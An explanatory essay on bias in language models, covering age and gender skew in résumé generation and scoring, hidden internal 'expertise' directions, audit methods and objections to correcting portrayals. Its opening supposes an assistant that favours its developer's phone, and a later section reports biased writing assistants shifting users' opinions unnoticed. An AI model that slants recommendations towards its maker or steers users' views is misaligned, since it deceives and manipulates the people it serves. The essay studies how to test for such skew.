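Slant towards a company could be the easiest of the three to test, because it ends in a purchase. Suppose an assistant's developer also sells phones, and the assistant recommends the developer's phone in 60% of answers. If that phone has 20% of the market and wins 40% of independent reviews, the assistant recommends it at 3 times its market share and 1.5 times its share of review wins. A matched-pair test would avoid the choice between these baselines. The auditor would swap the brand names on two lists of specifications and count how often the assistant still recommended the same brand.

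### When a portrayal reaches a decision

A skewed portrayal can also influence decisions about people. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan studied age because it can be checked against an objective record. US census data show no clear difference between the ages of men and women in the workforce. But in more than 1.3 million images and thousands of videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women were consistently younger than men. On the film database IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities.

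The researchers found the same pattern in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated 3,495 social roles with men and with old age. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" was towards the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" was towards the old and male end.

Some of this skew reflects real differences. Pictures of film stars, for example, may accurately show an industry that stops casting women as they age. The comparison with the census is stronger evidence of distortion, although the census figures break down age by sex only for broad industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

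Guilbeault and colleagues next looked for the skew in hiring. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. They then asked the same model to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

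The effects on scores were small. With occupation and name held fixed, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points out of 100, so a gap of 1.6 years would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points. Men gained about another 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. That could matter if an employer chose from the very top of a closely packed list, but the researchers did not simulate any selections. The model was also scoring people it had invented. A real applicant would correct a wrong graduation date before sending the résumé, though perhaps not a draft that undersold her experience. The experiment therefore shows a plausible way for portrayals to affect hiring decisions, but does not estimate how many people lose an interview as a result.

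### Skew that stays inside the model

Models can also be skewed in ways that their answers don't show. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such a skew in three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded each model's internal state as it processed sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and sentences by beginners. They then subtracted the average state for beginners from the average for experts to get a direction, and gave new states higher expertise scores the further they lay along it.

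The researchers then gave the models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations and added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Race and gender shifted the expertise score but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Stated income shifted both. The skew had no consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

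In a second test, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job from 111 résumés with names that signalled race and sex. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. But the researchers could change decisions by shifting a model's internal state along the hidden direction. Gemma 2 2B normally accepted 49.6% of the candidates, but it accepted 74.6% when shifted towards "expert" and 24.8% when shifted towards "beginner".

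One view is that a skew in how a model represents two applicants doesn't matter if the model treats them alike, because applicants care about the decision. Fuentes and Mueller applied an artificial push, which shows what the direction can do but not what a name does to it in ordinary use. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score doesn't simply measure how favorably the model rates a candidate.

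An output test covers only the prompts someone thought to try. Karvonen and Marks, for example, saw a clear racial gap only after adding details about the company to their prompts. The hiring test here was also small. If each group had 111 unrelated résumés and the model accepted half, a gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be significant. Using the same résumés for every group makes a test more sensitive, but finding no significant difference is still only weak evidence that the model is unbiased. A hidden skew seems best treated as a reason to test the model's outputs more thoroughly, with realistic prompts and borderline cases, rather than as a harm in itself.

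### Proposed remedies

Developers usually respond by filtering out offensive material. The *Nature* study's researchers think companies rely too much on simple filters, according to Stanford (2025). These filters miss a résumé whose candidate is 1.6 years too young, or the sixty-fourth story about Arthur, because neither contains anything offensive.

When someone will use the text to choose between people, the auditor can trace it to that decision and compute an ordinary selection rate. The résumé experiment by Cyberey's team showed that average scores can be a poor guide to who gets selected, so the case for doing this is strong. For the résumés in the *Nature* study, the missing step would be to pick the top scorers for each job and count the women. This method does not work for bedtime stories, because they do not lead to a decision.

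An auditor can state in advance what distribution the output should have, then measure the distance from it. Researchers seldom do this. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on omission and often had to infer what the researchers would have preferred the model to write. Testing against a declared target takes little work. About 100 independent answers are enough to distinguish a 60% share of men from an even split, and about 2,400 are enough for a 52% share.

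The target has to cover every category, including "unspecified". If the target were only to avoid assigning a gender without reason, OLMo 3 would do best of the six models in the animal study, even though only 3.2% of its stories have female characters. A model can also meet a numerical target and still write characters in stereotyped roles, as OLMo 3 does in its stories about workers.

Experiments on readers provide the only direct evidence of representational harm. Guilbeault and colleagues ran one with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, and a control group searched for things like apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. In the first group, participants who had picked a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who had picked one of a man.

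That figure exaggerates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose them. Someone who already imagined a job as one for young women could have picked a picture to match. Even participants in the control group gave estimates that were 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Seeing pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years, which is a better measure of the search's effect.

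There is stronger evidence that slanted writing assistants change opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about public issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the issues included the death penalty and fracking, and that warning people about the slant did not prevent the shift. An earlier abstract, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of the slant.

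Applying this result to stories would be a mistake. The assistant argued for a position inside an essay that the participant was writing, whereas a story with a 30-year-old hero makes no argument. The survey also came straight after the task. To test cumulative exposure, researchers would have to give randomly chosen readers stories with different casts of characters for weeks and measure their beliefs some time later. Neither the study of animals nor the study of older adults tested readers, and Finkley and colleagues leave that to future work.

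**Human coders** can catch condescension that a word list or sentiment score would miss. All five researchers in Sojib and colleagues' study first coded every younger- and older-adult story on one topic to agree on what to look for. They then divided up the other topics and read one story per model and age group. They found the phrase "despite her age" this way. The method shows that such sentences exist but not how common they are. The researchers also settled disagreements by discussion, which doesn't show how often independent readers would agree. Agreement can be poor, as it was when Deas and colleagues had native speakers judge stereotypes in dialect texts. Sojib and colleagues want older adults to take part in future evaluations, which would at least show whether they object to the same sentences as the researchers.

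### When a difference is not a harm

Many of these differences may hurt nobody. In one of GPT-5's stories, a grandson enlarges the text on his grandmother's transit app and teaches her touchscreen gestures. Families do this every day, and a reader could find it touching or useful. Sojib and colleagues accept that a young protagonist does not make a story biased; they object to the repetition. But readers also meet characters in books, films and their own lives, and anyone who wants a 50-year-old heroine can ask the model for one.

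Correcting a portrayal also means imposing somebody's standard. Finkley and colleagues want models to distribute genders more equally, and they list masculine, feminine, non-binary and trans characters. Equal shares of all four would match neither the population nor existing fiction, and many people would regard the choice as political. Liu and colleagues' definition openly depends on which social patterns the auditor thinks unjust, so an auditor who believed that reporters were too hard on the police would write a different "better" summary. The US government objects to disparate impact on the grounds that pressure for equal results leads employers to adjust them by race, and a similar objection can be made to correcting portrayals. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse.

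The objection is weakest where the output can be checked against facts. A summary that leaves out who fired a gun has lost information that was in the article, and a résumé that understates a woman's years of experience is inaccurate whatever anyone thinks about equality. The objection is strongest for fiction, where there is no correct age for a character.

Leaving the model alone is not neutral even here, because developers already shape its stories through the data they choose and the answers they reward, usually without saying what cast of characters they want. They could publish the distribution of ages and sexes a model produces when a request doesn't specify them, and make it easy for users to change. People could then debate what the default should be without first having to agree that the current one harms readers, which nobody has yet tested for most of these skews.
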